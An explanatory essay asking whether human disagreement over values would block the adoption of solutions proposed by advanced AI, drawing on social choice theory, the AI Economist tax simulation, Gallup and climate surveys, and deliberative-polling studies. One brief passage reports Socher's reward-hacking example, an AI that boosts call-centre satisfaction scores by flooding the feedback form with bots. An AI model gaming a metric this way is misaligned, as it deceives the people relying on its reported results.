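# Would human disagreement over values and priorities block the solutions that advanced AI proposes?

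## What is the argument that disagreement would block AI's solutions?

Many people who build artificial intelligence (AI) expect advanced AI to solve social problems that people have long struggled to solve, such as disease, poverty and climate change. *Advanced AI* means AI that outperforms the best human experts at most intellectual work, including research and planning. They believe that once such a system has found the cure or drafted the policy, the remaining work will be comparatively easy.

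Some writers think the hard part comes after AI has proposed a solution. People disagree about which problems matter most and which remedies are acceptable, and advice from a smarter AI may not settle those disagreements. A *remedy* here is any proposed solution to a social problem, whether a technology, a policy or an institution. *Adoption* means putting a remedy into use widely enough to affect the problem, not just inventing or announcing it. A vaccine, for example, is adopted when enough people take it to slow the disease.

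The historian H. W. Brands argues in a 2026 newsletter essay that disagreement would block AI's solutions. He writes that societies usually stall because people "can't or won't choose among competing values", and rarely because they lack intelligence. Opponents and defenders of abortion rights reach different conclusions, however well they reason, because they start from different premises. Some citizens tolerate inefficient government programmes because of what they provide, while others think the inefficiency outweighs the benefits. Some value the dynamism of capitalism and see inequality as a spur to self-improvement, while others fear that inequality harms democracy.

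Brands proposes two tests. He first asks readers to pick a position they hold strongly and say whether more information, more intelligently conveyed, could change their minds. He expects few to say yes. He then asks whether they would let their political opponents have the latest AI model. Anyone who thinks their opponents are just unintelligent should say yes, since smarter opponents would come to agree with them, but he suspects that many would refuse. Both tests rely on people's predictions of their own behavior, and neither isolates the effect of values. A person can be just as unwilling to change their mind about a factual question, such as whether a vaccine is safe, and can want to keep a powerful tool from rivals simply because the rivals' gain would be their loss.

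Richard Socher, who runs the AI company you.com, argues in *Before superintelligent AI can solve major challenges* (World Economic Forum, January 2026) that disagreement causes trouble before the AI even begins work. Someone who asks an AI to solve economic inequality might mean equal incomes or equal opportunities. They might want to keep some inequality as an incentive to innovate, and they might or might not accept slower growth in exchange for less inequality. Nations disagree on such questions, and so do people within them. Until they agree on what "solved" means, nobody can tell the AI what to aim at. Socher had met this difficulty when he helped build an AI that designed taxes for a simulated economy.

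Socher also worries about what researchers call reward hacking, where an AI meets the stated goal but misses its purpose. This can happen even when a person knows exactly what he wants, because he may not state it in full. In Socher's example, an AI told to raise a call centre's satisfaction scores sends in a million bots to fill out the feedback form. People with identical values would face this problem too, so it isn't part of the argument from disagreement.

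### The argument in steps

Neither writer sets out his reasoning as a proof. Put together, their essays yield something like this:

1. People rank society's problems differently.
2. They also reject one another's remedies, even for problems that they all want to solve.
3. The cause is value disagreement, which more intelligence cannot settle.
4. Adoption of a remedy needs agreement.
5. So people will not adopt the remedies that advanced AI proposes.

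Either premise 1 or premise 2 can be true without the other, although they look similar. Two people who both consider climate change the top priority may disagree strongly about nuclear power. A carbon tax may be acceptable to two people who rank climate change differently, if one wants to slow warming and the other wants the government to use the revenue to cut income tax.

The step to 5 depends on how widely the premises apply. Brands grants that AI may do some of what enthusiasts promise, and his list of their promises includes a cure for cancer. Deadlock over abortion is no evidence that disagreement would block a remedy nearly everyone wants. So the conclusion covers at most the remedies people disagree about, and how many of the important ones are disputed is an empirical question. The step also assumes that if intelligence cannot bring the parties to agree, nothing else will. But a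 bargain, exhaustion or the passing of a generation might, in which case premises 3 and 4 could both be true and the conclusion false.

### Four ways to fail to adopt a carbon tax

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and "value disagreement" needs a careful definition. For example, a society might fail to adopt a carbon tax (a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide that a business or household emits) for several quite different reasons.

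Suppose two voters agree on everything the tax would do, including how much it would slow warming and raise heating bills, and neither stands to gain or lose by it. One still opposes it because she thinks it wrong to make poor people pay now for the benefit of richer people a century away. The other thinks that a person's date of birth makes no moral difference. They have a *value disagreement*, which is one that would remain if all parties shared the same factual beliefs and had nothing personal at stake. People can have a value disagreement even if they share the same first principles. Both voters might hold that the polluter should pay, but differ over whether the polluter is the firm that mines the coal or the family that burns it, and no further fact would settle the question.

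*Factual disagreement* is disagreement about what is true or what a remedy would do. Two economists may want the same outcome, but one expects the tax to halve emissions from power stations, while the other expects factories to move abroad and emit just as much there.

A coal miner might believe the first economist and care about future generations, but still vote against the tax because it would close his mine. In a *conflict of interest* like this one, people oppose a remedy because it would make them worse off, whatever their values. Enough compensation might change his vote without changing his opinions.

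Finally, the tax might fail even if nobody objects to it. In a *collective action problem*, everyone would be better off if all acted, but each does better by leaving the cost to others. Every country might prefer all countries taxing carbon to none doing so, yet each might still do best by letting the others bear the expense.

Real disagreements mix these, as do the examples in Brands's essay. Abortion comes closest to a pure value disagreement. The two people who argue about inequality also seem to differ over whether it spurs effort and whether it undermines democracy, which are both at least partly questions of fact. The two who argue about government programmes might disagree only about how wasteful the programmes are. Near the end, where he suggests that an AI draft the federal budget, Brands writes of "competing interests" instead of competing values, and a premise about values does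 not cover competing interests.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* reports that many modern writers use moral disagreement to argue against moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of human practices and thinking, while others use it to argue for realism. Premise 3 is compatible with either position because it requires only that people keep disagreeing however much intelligence they can draw on, whether or not one side is right.

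### Other explanations of the same deadlock

Several writers agree with Brands that societies don't lack intelligence, but blame something other than values. Peter Levine, a scholar of civic life at Tufts University, wrote some years earlier, when the world held about 7.5 billion people. He estimated that this was roughly ten times as many brains as in 1800 (seven or eight times would be closer), and doubted that the human condition had improved enormously as a result. That doubt is open to dispute, since life expectancy has more than doubled since 1800. Levine argues that even when people agree on goals, it is hard to coordinate their behaviour in pursuit of them. He also lists other obstacles, including clashes of interest between people who need to live off the same land, some people's wish to dominate or spite others, and physical limits that no intelligence can overcome.

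Brands thinks that people want different things, and Levine thinks that they often fail to get even what they jointly want. Evidence for one claim need not support the other. If surveys found that citizens nearly everywhere wanted a carbon tax but no government would adopt one first, that would support Levine's claim and leave Brands with one less example. A small committee that had every means of coordinating and still split over abortion would support Brands's claim but not Levine's.

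The two accounts also differ in how much AI could help. Levine concedes that a single machine with the computing power of a million people would be much better coordinated than a million people are, and that its designers could give it consistent goals. But he worries that corporations and states will build many such machines for conflicting purposes, and that someone will then have to coordinate the machines. He adds that human coordination already sets a high standard, since thousands of producers and vendors, guided by prices alone, supply a city with roughly the bread it needs each day. Better coordination would not resolve the dispute over abortion, because the two sides would still disagree.

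Caitlin Johnstone (2026), in *AI Won't Solve Humanity's Problems*, responds to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who had said that superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) would create new opportunities for all people. She says that humanity has for generations had the means to end extreme poverty and stop destroying the biosphere, but that the people with power and money "actively stop it from happening". In the terms above, this is a conflict of interest between very unequal sides. Her view supports the argument's conclusion but undercuts premise 3, because if she is right, the remedies would go unused even if ordinary people agreed on their values. Johnstone gives no case histories, so her essay is more useful as a statement of the position than as evidence for it.

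In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (October 2025), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama responds to an engineer from a leading AI firm who suggested that AI would soon be able to provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good municipal water system looks like, but many of them have reasons to resist building one. Residents do not want to pay more for water, unionised workers do not want to lose their jobs to automation, business owners do not want crews tearing up the streets, and armed "water mafias" make their living by reselling cheap water at extortionate prices. These are all conflicts of interest. The only person in his example with different priorities is a finance minister who believes that other needs come first, and even he may share everyone's values and simply be short of money.

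### Whose agreement, and what kind?

Dror Poleg states premise 4 most fully in *intelligence is not the bottleneck*. He imagines a city of superintelligent cars, each seeking the fastest route for its own passenger. The streets would still jam. A system that controlled all the cars and held some back so the rest could flow might clear the streets, but he wonders whether people would submit to it. He argues that they lack agreement on who decides, who has to make sacrifices, who gets priority and what happens to those who refuse.

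Saying that such a system "needs" agreement could mean that it won't be adopted without agreement, or that nobody should impose it without agreement. Poleg considers both. He suspects that AI's real advantage may be its ability to persuade, monitor and enforce on a scale beyond any human institution, and he asks whether that is a nightmare or a dream. Step 5 follows only from the first meaning, because a government that wrongly imposes a solution has still adopted it.

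Adopting a solution usually doesn't require everyone's agreement either. A policy change requires the consent of the *veto players*, the people or bodies that can each block it, such as a president or the upper house of a legislature. Some remedies may need little political consent. One example is a *technological fix*, a technology that reduces a problem without first changing people's behaviour or values. Cheap solar panels, for instance, can cut the emissions of a household that doesn't care about the climate.

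People can also consent to a remedy without changing their minds about it. In a *moral trade*, parties with different moral views each give up what they care about less. A voter who cares most about animal welfare might back the carbon tax in return for a neighbour's vote against factory farms. These deals have *transaction costs*, which are the costs of finding the affected parties, negotiating with them and enforcing the agreement. If they are too high, even a deal that would suit everyone can fail.

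### Stopping, delaying and reshaping adoption

The conclusion in step 5 is the strongest of three claims that writers on this subject tend not to distinguish. Disagreement *stops* adoption if no carbon tax ever covers enough emissions to matter. It *delays* adoption if the tax arrives twenty years after economists had a workable design. It *reshapes* adoption if legislators subsidise wind farms instead, or pass the tax with an exemption for farmers and a rebate for every household.

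These claims need different evidence. If a remedy has gone unused for thirty years, its history alone cannot show whether it has been stopped or only delayed, because it could still be adopted next year. Reshaping need not take any extra time, since a legislature might pass the wind subsidy in the same session that it rejects the carbon tax. The finding also depends on whether one tracks the remedy or the problem, because emissions might fall even though the tax was defeated.

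If disagreement stops adoption, better AI will help little with contested problems, however fast it improves. If disagreement delays adoption, the harm depends on how many years are lost, and developing remedies faster still helps eventually. If it changes which remedies are adopted, people get ones the AI didn't rank first. These may be less effective or more expensive, but they may also be fairer where the objectors had a point.

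Proponents vary in how much they claim. Brands writes that Congress often becomes paralysed and that nothing gets done, and Johnstone describes an obstruction that has lasted for generations, so both claim that disagreement stops action. Socher wants people to define success before they set an AI to work, which would take time, but he thinks it senseless to define everything in the abstract and would have regulators act industry by industry, as AI begins to touch people's lives. Fukuyama expects AI to be transformative in many ways but doubts, partly for material reasons, that it will raise growth in rich economies from 2 or 3 per cent a year to the 10 or 20 per cent that some predict. Poleg describes people who want less traffic but do not want anyone to tell them when they can drive. A city full of such people might well reshape the solution by settling for a weaker system than the one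 its engineers proposed.

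## Can conflicting priorities be combined into one goal for an AI to pursue?

Suppose a country wants an advanced AI to plan its public spending, and has to tell the AI which of three problems to put first. Its citizens fall into three groups of equal size, which rank the problems like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate group | climate | poverty | disease |
| Poverty group | poverty | disease | climate |
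| Disease group | disease | climate | poverty |

Premise 1 of the argument, that people rank society's problems differently, is true of this country. How much that matters depends on whether the country can combine the three rankings into one.

Majority voting will not combine these priorities into one goal. Climate beats poverty by two groups to one, because the disease group sides with the climate group. Poverty beats disease and disease beats climate by the same margin. Whichever problem the AI puts first, two thirds of the citizens would prefer that it start with a particular other one. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785. Each group's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when someone adds up the votes, so more intelligent voters with the same priorities would produce it too.

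If the country votes in two rounds, with the winner of the first facing the remaining problem in the second, the problem held back for the second round always wins. Whoever sets the order therefore picks the result, even though every vote is an honest majority vote. An AI given that job would have considerable power.

A government can fund all three causes. But if each group cares only about the money for its own top cause, every split of a fixed budget loses to another that takes money from one cause and shares it between the other two, because two of the three groups will vote for the change. Such a cycle does not have to end in deadlock, since legislatures do pass budgets, often by bargaining. Each group could also rank the causes in any of six ways, which makes 216 combinations for three groups, and only 12 of those produce a cycle. People don't pick their rankings at random, so only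 surveys can show how close a real country comes to one of the 12.

### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps the fault lies with voting on pairs, and some better rule would merge the rankings properly. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no rule can do everything one might reasonably ask of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists his conditions, which in plain words are:

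- The rule gives an answer whatever rankings people turn out to hold.
- The answer is a consistent ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, the combined ranking puts it higher.
- There is no one person whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.
- The order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

When there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions.

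The Borda count, for example, gives an option more points the higher each person ranks it. It never produces a cycle (in the country above, all three problems tie), but it breaks the last condition. Suppose three officials rank four projects. One puts A first and B second, the other two reverse that order, and all three put C and D at the bottom. First place earns four points and last place earns one, so B wins by 11 to 10. If the official who favours A moves B to the bottom of her list, B drops to 9 points and A wins, though nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

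She may also submit a ranking she doesn't mean. When critics pointed this out, Jean-Charles de Borda, the eighteenth-century Frenchman the count is named after, reportedly answered that he had intended it for honest people. Citizens would be similarly tempted to mislead an AI that learned their country's priorities by watching them. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of rules and policies designed by AI, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) warn that people who know their behaviour will train such a system may try to sway it.

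Arrow was looking for one rule that would work for every set of rankings people might hold, chosen before anyone knows what they are. A country with a single decision to make needs much less. If it has only two options, majority voting satisfies all five conditions. If it has more, there is still a clear winner when one option beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote, even though the same procedure would have failed with different voters. The political scientist William Riker therefore went too far when he took Arrow's theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea.

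Arrow also allowed people to report only the order in which they rank the options. If voters instead grade each option as good, acceptable or terrible, then ranking the options by their middle grade meets versions of all five conditions. Arrow acknowledged this possibility in a 2012 interview. But the method relies on people meaning roughly the same thing by "good". If their standards may differ widely, an impossibility much like Arrow's returns. The economist Amartya Sen found that numerical measures of how strongly each person feels don't help either, unless the numbers can be compared between people. An AI might estimate strength of feeling far better than any opinion poll, but someone would still have to decide how much one person's strong wish should count against another's mild one, and that is partly a moral question.

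### How a formula decides between two taxes

Researchers who build AI planners have written down a goal instead of waiting for a perfect voting rule. One example is the AI Economist, a tax-designing system that Socher helped to build.

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) describes a small simulated economy in which four or ten AI workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A house earns an unskilled worker 10 coins and a highly skilled one up to 30. At the start of each simulated year, an AI planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end the simulation divides the revenue equally among the workers. The workers and the planner all learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score. A worker's score rises with after-tax income and falls with effort. In the best-known version, the planner's score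 is equality multiplied by productivity, which is the workers' total income. Equality is calculated by rescaling the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, so that it equals 1 if all the workers have the same amount of money and 0 if one of them has everything.

With four workers, the AI's taxes scored 12 per cent higher than those from a leading formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. An earlier paper of the same name, by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), reported 47 per cent more equality and 11 per cent less productivity than in an untaxed economy. They also tested an AI-designed tax on human players, who earned real money. It balanced equality and productivity about as well as the Saez formula.

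Multiplying the two quantities amounts to a judgement that 1 per cent more equality is worth 1 per cent of output. Nothing in the simulated economy makes that exchange rate correct. To see how much depends on it, take two invented policies:

| | Equality | Output | Equality × output | √Equality × output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 70.7 |
| Policy B | 0.7 | 80 | 56 | 66.9 |

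Policy B wins on the product. If the formula uses the square root of equality instead, equality counts for about half as much and policy A wins. Equality can be raised to any power, and a higher power gives it more weight. The winner changes from A to B at a power of about 0.66. The choice of power doesn't change the effects of either policy, so an AI that predicted those effects perfectly would still recommend A to a client who chose 0.6 and B to one who chose 0.7.

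The choice of goal also mattered in the simulation. Zheng and colleagues gave the planner an alternative goal, the total wellbeing of the workers, with poorer workers counting for more. The Saez taxes always did better than a simplified version of American federal income tax by that measure, but the American-style tax often did better when the goal was equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. The AI planner did better than both on either goal, but with ten workers it learned different taxes for each goal.

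Any formula also leaves things out. Socher asks what would have happened if the AI had met its goal while destroying the environment, or had made everyone equal and miserable. The product of equality and productivity doesn't directly account for how hard people work, so a tax that drove every worker to exhaustion could score well. The formula also leaves out political appeal. Tacchetti and colleagues, including David Parkes, who had worked on the AI Economist, note that its marginal tax rates in the original study exceeded 50 per cent at every income level and reached 80 per cent for some lower earners. They doubt that voters would accept this.

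An AI can also learn its goal from votes, without anyone writing a formula. In an experiment that Tacchetti and colleagues review, four players received coins each round and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the game then enlarged. One player got ten coins, and the others as few as two. Researchers trained an AI to share out the pool so as to win the most votes from simulated players modelled on real ones. The AI learned to reward people for the fraction of their coins they gave, and to return very little to those who gave a small fraction. New human players preferred its scheme to several the researchers had devised, and to schemes run by other people.

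This AI found a popular compromise between ideas from the left and the right, but the researchers still decided whom to ask and how to count the votes. They used a simple majority, in a game where three of the four players usually started out poorer than the fourth. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that counting votes this way risks overriding minorities with legitimate objections.

### Problems that resist a formula

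The AI Economist's designers knew they were designing a tax, but planners often have to decide first what the problem is. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, called social problems "wicked" partly because the way a problem is stated already favours a remedy. A planner who describes poverty as a lack of skills has more or less chosen a training programme. One who describes it as a lack of jobs will look to investment, and one who describes it as a lack of money will look to cash payments. Rittel and Webber concluded that it makes no sense to speak of "optimal solutions" to social problems without first imposing severe qualifications.

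AI should help with the part of this difficulty that is factual. An advanced AI could work through every description of poverty in parallel and estimate what training, investment and cash would each achieve. But its estimates would not settle what counts as success. If a family stays above the poverty line only because of a permanent benefit, someone whose aim was to raise incomes would call that a success, while someone whose aim was self-support would call it a failure.

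The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that some values share no common measure. Spizzirri (2026) applies this claim to AI in *The Specification Trap*. On his reading of Berlin, liberty, equality, justice and mercy cannot be ranked on a single scale, and no correct weights for them exist. A scoring formula gives every outcome a number, and so ranks every pair of outcomes. If Berlin was right, any such formula ranks some pairs that have no real order.

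Philosophers have a test for telling this condition apart from a tie. Suppose a town council cannot say whether a hospice or a museum would be the better use of a building. If the two were equally valuable, adding a slightly better garden to the hospice plan would settle the matter. If the council still can't choose after that change, the original options were not equal. However, the test doesn't rule out the possibility that a ranking exists and the councillors are just unsure of it.

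Berlin's difficulty would remain even if everyone shared the same values, because a lone ruler who wanted both liberty and equality would face it too. People can still make decisions despite it. The council will open something in the building, and may have good reasons for its choice, even if it cannot show on any scale that it chose the better option.

### Choosing without a common ranking

Many disputes are simpler than the one between climate, poverty and disease, because the options lie along a line. Suppose voters disagree over whether a carbon tax should be $20, $60 or $120 a tonne. Most will have a favourite level and will like other levels less the further they are from it. Such preferences are called *single-peaked*. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if every voter's preferences are single-peaked along the same line, and the number of voters is odd, majority voting on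 pairs never cycles. Even if the voters disagree about the right level, the winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other.

Black's result doesn't help the country described at the start of this section, because no way of arranging Condorcet's three options along a line makes all three rankings single-peaked (Morreau 2025, *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*). The result is more useful once people have agreed on a remedy and are arguing about how much of it they want.

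Sen proposed a *partial ranking*, which puts one option above another only where every reasonable weighting agrees and leaves the remaining pairs unranked. He remarked that nobody needs a precise scale of happiness to judge that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost. In the example of policies A and B, suppose citizens disagree about how much equality matters, but none of them would raise it to a power below 0.7. They all prefer B and can adopt it without settling their disagreement.

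The tax that Zheng and colleagues reported in 2020 does well by this standard. It produces 47 per cent more equality and 11 per cent less output than having no tax, so it scores higher whenever equality is raised to a power above about 0.3. In that simulated economy, many people who disagree about how much equality is worth could therefore agree on the tax. Zheng and colleagues do not consider such results ready for use in real policy.

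The political scientist Charles Lindblom doubted that officials should begin with a list of goals. In *The science of "muddling" through*, Lindblom (1959) imagines an administrator responsible for policy on inflation. In principle, she could rank full employment, business profits, small savings and preventing a stock market crash by importance, then score every policy against the list. Lindblom thought that real administrators could not do this, and that they instead compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. As the University of Utah's *Muddling Through* summarizes his test, a policy is typically good if analysts agree on it, even if they don't agree that it is the best means to a shared objective. In one of his examples, liberals and conservatives in the US Congress both voted to extend old-age insurance, the liberals to strengthen federal welfare and the conservatives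 to weaken unions' demands for private pensions.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later coined the term *incompletely theorized agreements* for cases where people agree on a particular outcome without agreeing on the reasons for it. People may agree to protect an endangered species because God made it, because it might yield a medicine, or because they like knowing that it exists. But people who never agreed on the reasons may disagree about the next case. For example, they could split over whether to protect a beetle that has no medical promise and that nobody admires.

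Lindblom's advice conflicts with that of Socher, who wants people to define success before they set an AI to work. For some problems, defining success first could do harm. If Congress had been required to write down a single objective for old-age insurance, liberals and conservatives might have found that they shared none. An AI that asked only which policies each side could accept would have had a better chance of finding one acceptable to both.

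### What an AI could contribute

An AI could do much of this work well. It could search for policies that beat the existing candidates on every count. In the invented example, a policy with equality of 0.7 and output of 100 would be at least as good as both A and B in each column, and anyone who values both equality and output would prefer it. But it would not necessarily be better for every person. Suppose a reform changes the incomes of two households from 90 and 10 to 60 and 50. Total income and equality both rise, but the richer household loses a third of its income. Because the total has grown, the government could compensate that household and leave the two with 90 and 20. The poorer household would then be better off than before the reform and the richer one no worse off, but most of the gain in equality would be gone. An advanced AI could find many such possibilities and show who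 would lose under each one and how much.

After discarding every policy that another policy beats on all counts, the AI will usually be left with several, each better than the others in some respect. Spizzirri argues that it can choose among these in only three ways. It can apply a hidden weighting, which brings back the common measure that Berlin said does not exist. It can choose arbitrarily, or it can ask people, which he says would be impractical to do for every decision.

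His objection to asking people is strong for a system that moderates online posts, since it must weigh free expression against safety too often for people to supervise. The objection is much weaker for the solutions considered here. A country decides on a carbon tax only occasionally, and its legislature can make that choice itself using the AI's list of trade-offs. If the legislators asked the AI which option was best, its answer would depend on a weighting of the priorities that they had given it or that it had acquired in training.

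## How much of public disagreement is really about values?

According to Premise 3, people disagree because of their values, and more intelligence cannot settle such disagreements. A perfect test would give both sides of a dispute the same factual beliefs, remove whatever either side stood to gain or lose, and see whether they still disagreed. No researcher can do that with real people, but several have done parts of it by polling people, showing them evidence, or bringing opponents together for a weekend.

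### Which problems people put first

In 2025 the polling company Gallup asked about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing their country. According to Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), the economy came first or tied for first in 71 countries. A median of 23 per cent of adults named it, compared with 10 per cent for work, 8 per cent for politics, 7 per cent for safety, and 3 per cent each for health and the environment.

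People rank problems differently. In the typical country, three quarters of adults did not choose the most popular answer worldwide. But much of the variation follows their circumstances. In countries with violent conflict, security dominates the answers. In poor countries, 38 per cent of people named the economy or the cost of food and shelter, against 21 per cent in rich ones. Work was the answer of 17 per cent of unemployed people and 10 per cent of employed people. In New Zealand, 49 per cent of young adults gave an economic answer, compared with 26 per cent of the oldest. A 25-year-old who can't afford the rent and a pensioner who owns her house may have the same values but different problems.

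The wording of the question also matters. Ipsos' *What Worries the World* (2026) asks people in 30 countries to pick three worries from a list. In February 2026, crime and violence came top with 33 per cent, ahead of inflation with 29. The list separates inflation from poverty and inequality, which splits the economic vote, and the poll covers fewer countries. An AI that took its priorities from opinion polls might start with crime or with the economy, depending on which poll it used. Neither poll collects full rankings, so neither can show whether a country has a Condorcet cycle.

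The World Values Survey, which researchers have repeated since 1981, comes closer to measuring values. It asks, for instance, whether abortion and homosexuality can ever be justified, and Swedes and Nigerians give very different answers. Those differences would matter a lot for the adoption of a new contraceptive, and much less for that of a cheaper malaria drug.

### Climate action and other people's views of it

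Andre, Boneva and colleagues, in *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (2024), surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Of these, 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their income to fight global warming, and 89 per cent wanted more political action. On average, people guessed that only 43 per cent of their compatriots would give the money, and Our World in Data notes that people guessed too low in every country.

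A factual mistake about what other people want can look like a clash of values. Suppose a woman would pay for climate action if most others did. If she wrongly thinks that most of her neighbours would refuse, she may refuse too, and they may conclude the same about her. The collective action problem then persists partly because people don't know what the others want, which an AI or a newspaper could tell them.

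The 69 per cent figure probably overstates people's willingness to give, because saying yes to an interviewer doesn't commit anyone to paying. The questions also didn't cover particular remedies, and someone who would give up 1 per cent of her income may still object to a nuclear power station near her home. Still, the figure is far higher than the 3 per cent who told Gallup that the environment was their country's main problem. People will evidently support work on a problem they don't rank first, so differences in ranking need not stop a government from acting on several problems at once.

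### What a weekend of discussion changed

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to find out what people would think about an issue if they had time to study it. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a large American example, America in One Room. In September 2019, a random sample of 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas. They read briefing papers that experts from opposing sides had checked, talked in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Nobody asked them to reach a consensus. Before and after the weekend, each voter privately rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending.

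The researchers classed 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarised, meaning that most Democrats were on one side and most Republicans on the other, with at least 15 per cent of each party at opposite ends of the scale. All 47 came from presidential candidates and other policymakers.

On 20 of the 26 polarised proposals, the parties moved significantly closer together than they did in the control group, or ended up on the same side. Some changes were very large. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 per cent to 40. Republican support for rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, rose from 23 per cent to 62. Among Democrats, support for a government savings bond for every newborn fell from 62 per cent to 21, and support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 82 per cent to 59.

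Averaging the ratings that Fishkin and colleagues published gives the typical distance between the parties, in points on the 0 to 10 scale:

| Polarised proposals on | Number | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 5 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 34% |
| Economy and taxes | 7 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 26% |
| Health care | 5 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 26% |
| Foreign policy | 3 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 23% |
| Environment | 6 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 9% |
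| All | 26 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 23% |

The gap grew slightly, though by no more than chance could explain, on three proposals: a Green New Deal that would invest heavily in infrastructure and renewable energy, an expansion of oil and gas production, and taxing capital gains at the same rate as wages.

A change of mind after deliberation does not prove that the original disagreement was factual. The Democrats who turned against the economic proposals worried about the national debt and about setting a single minimum wage for places with very different conditions, which are mostly concerns about what the policies would do. Changes of mind on immigration are harder to classify. Many participants talked about relatives or acquaintances without legal status. A Republican who softened his view after hearing such a story may have learned something new about these people's lives or started to give their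 interests more weight, and his questionnaire score would be the same either way.

Fishkin and colleagues also note that in earlier deliberative polls, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. An AI that only handed out excellent briefing papers might therefore achieve much less than the weekend in Dallas, unless it could provide discussion too.

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again ten months later and found that the participants' policy views had moved much of the way back toward where they started. Measured against the control group, the long-term effect on those views seemed to disappear. But participants did become more engaged in politics, and in their 2020 voting intentions they favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with 4 in the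 control group.

A later event on electoral reform had somewhat more lasting results. In a follow-up, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* reports that Republican support for letting people with felony convictions vote after prison rose from 35 to 57 per cent, and was still 48 per cent three months later.

The reversal in the first experiment probably happened because many people take their views on particular policies from the news and the people around them, and their values leave room for more than one position. If participants' views had followed directly from fixed values, a weekend of discussion should not have moved them so far, and more of the change should have lasted if they had only lacked information. Fishkin and colleagues argue that the reversal does no harm when a government only wants advice, since it can act on the participants' judgement soon after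 the discussion. The reversal matters more for a solution that needs public support for twenty years.

### Doubting the problem because of the remedy

Values can shape what people believe about the facts, so the two are not always separate causes of disagreement. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) suggests that people who dislike the usual remedy for a problem become less willing to believe the problem exists.

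In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and then read about a possible response. Among Republicans, 22 per cent said they expected at least that much warming when the response was a carbon tax or other regulation, compared with 55 per cent when it relied on the free market and green technology. Democrats' beliefs were the same in both cases. In another experiment, supporters of gun control played down the frequency of violent break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

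If the effect is real, some apparently factual disputes would persist no matter how much evidence there was about the problem, which supports premise 3. It would also mean that an AI might make doubters more willing to accept the evidence by devising a remedy they liked better.

This result is tentative, however. Each experiment had only 120 to 188 participants, according to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), and the researchers themselves called for larger samples. No large direct replication seems to have appeared since.

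A much bigger experiment tested a related idea and found no effect. Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, let some participants take $20 that would otherwise have gone to a climate charity. About 41 per cent took it. If people bend their beliefs to excuse their behaviour, this group should have claimed that more scientists doubt human-made climate change. They guessed that 33 in 100 scientists doubt it, while a control group that was not offered the money guessed 36, a difference small enough to be chance. The experiment shows that $20 was not enough to distort people's beliefs, but it tested self-interest and leaves open whether a dislike of government regulation might distort them.

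### Do better reasoners disagree more?

The legal scholar Dan Kahan's broader theory of *cultural cognition* holds that people fit their beliefs about risks to the values of their social group. According to *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication*, he and his colleagues asked 1,500 American adults what most scientists think about climate change, nuclear waste and handguns. Those who favoured hierarchy and individualism gave significantly different answers from those who favoured equality and community. Critics say the theory never clearly defines culture and confuses it with values, worldviews and political ideology. The survey's correlation also can't show that the values came first, since people may get both their values and their beliefs about scientists from the same friends.

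One of Kahan's experiments would, if correct, be excellent evidence for premise 3. He and his colleagues showed people a small table of numbers that was easy to misread. They told some people that it showed whether a skin cream worked, and others that it showed whether a gun ban had reduced crime. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream version. On the gun ban version, their skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most skilled people were also the most divided. By the same logic, if each party had a brilliant AI to reason with, they might disagree even more.

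Other researchers have mostly failed to find this pattern. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) repeated the test on five contentious issues with a large, nationally representative sample of Americans. People with better numerical skills read the tables more accurately whether or not they liked the result. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues) used tables about immigration policy and also found no extra polarisation among more numerate people. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* tested 1,114 Democrats and Republicans and found the two groups about equally accurate on masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

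Kahan has disputed some of the failed replications. In emails that appear in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), he complains that one differed from his study in sample size and in the range of its participants' numerical skill and ideology. But *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* points out that Stagnaro and colleagues took concerns about earlier replications into account and still did not find the effect.

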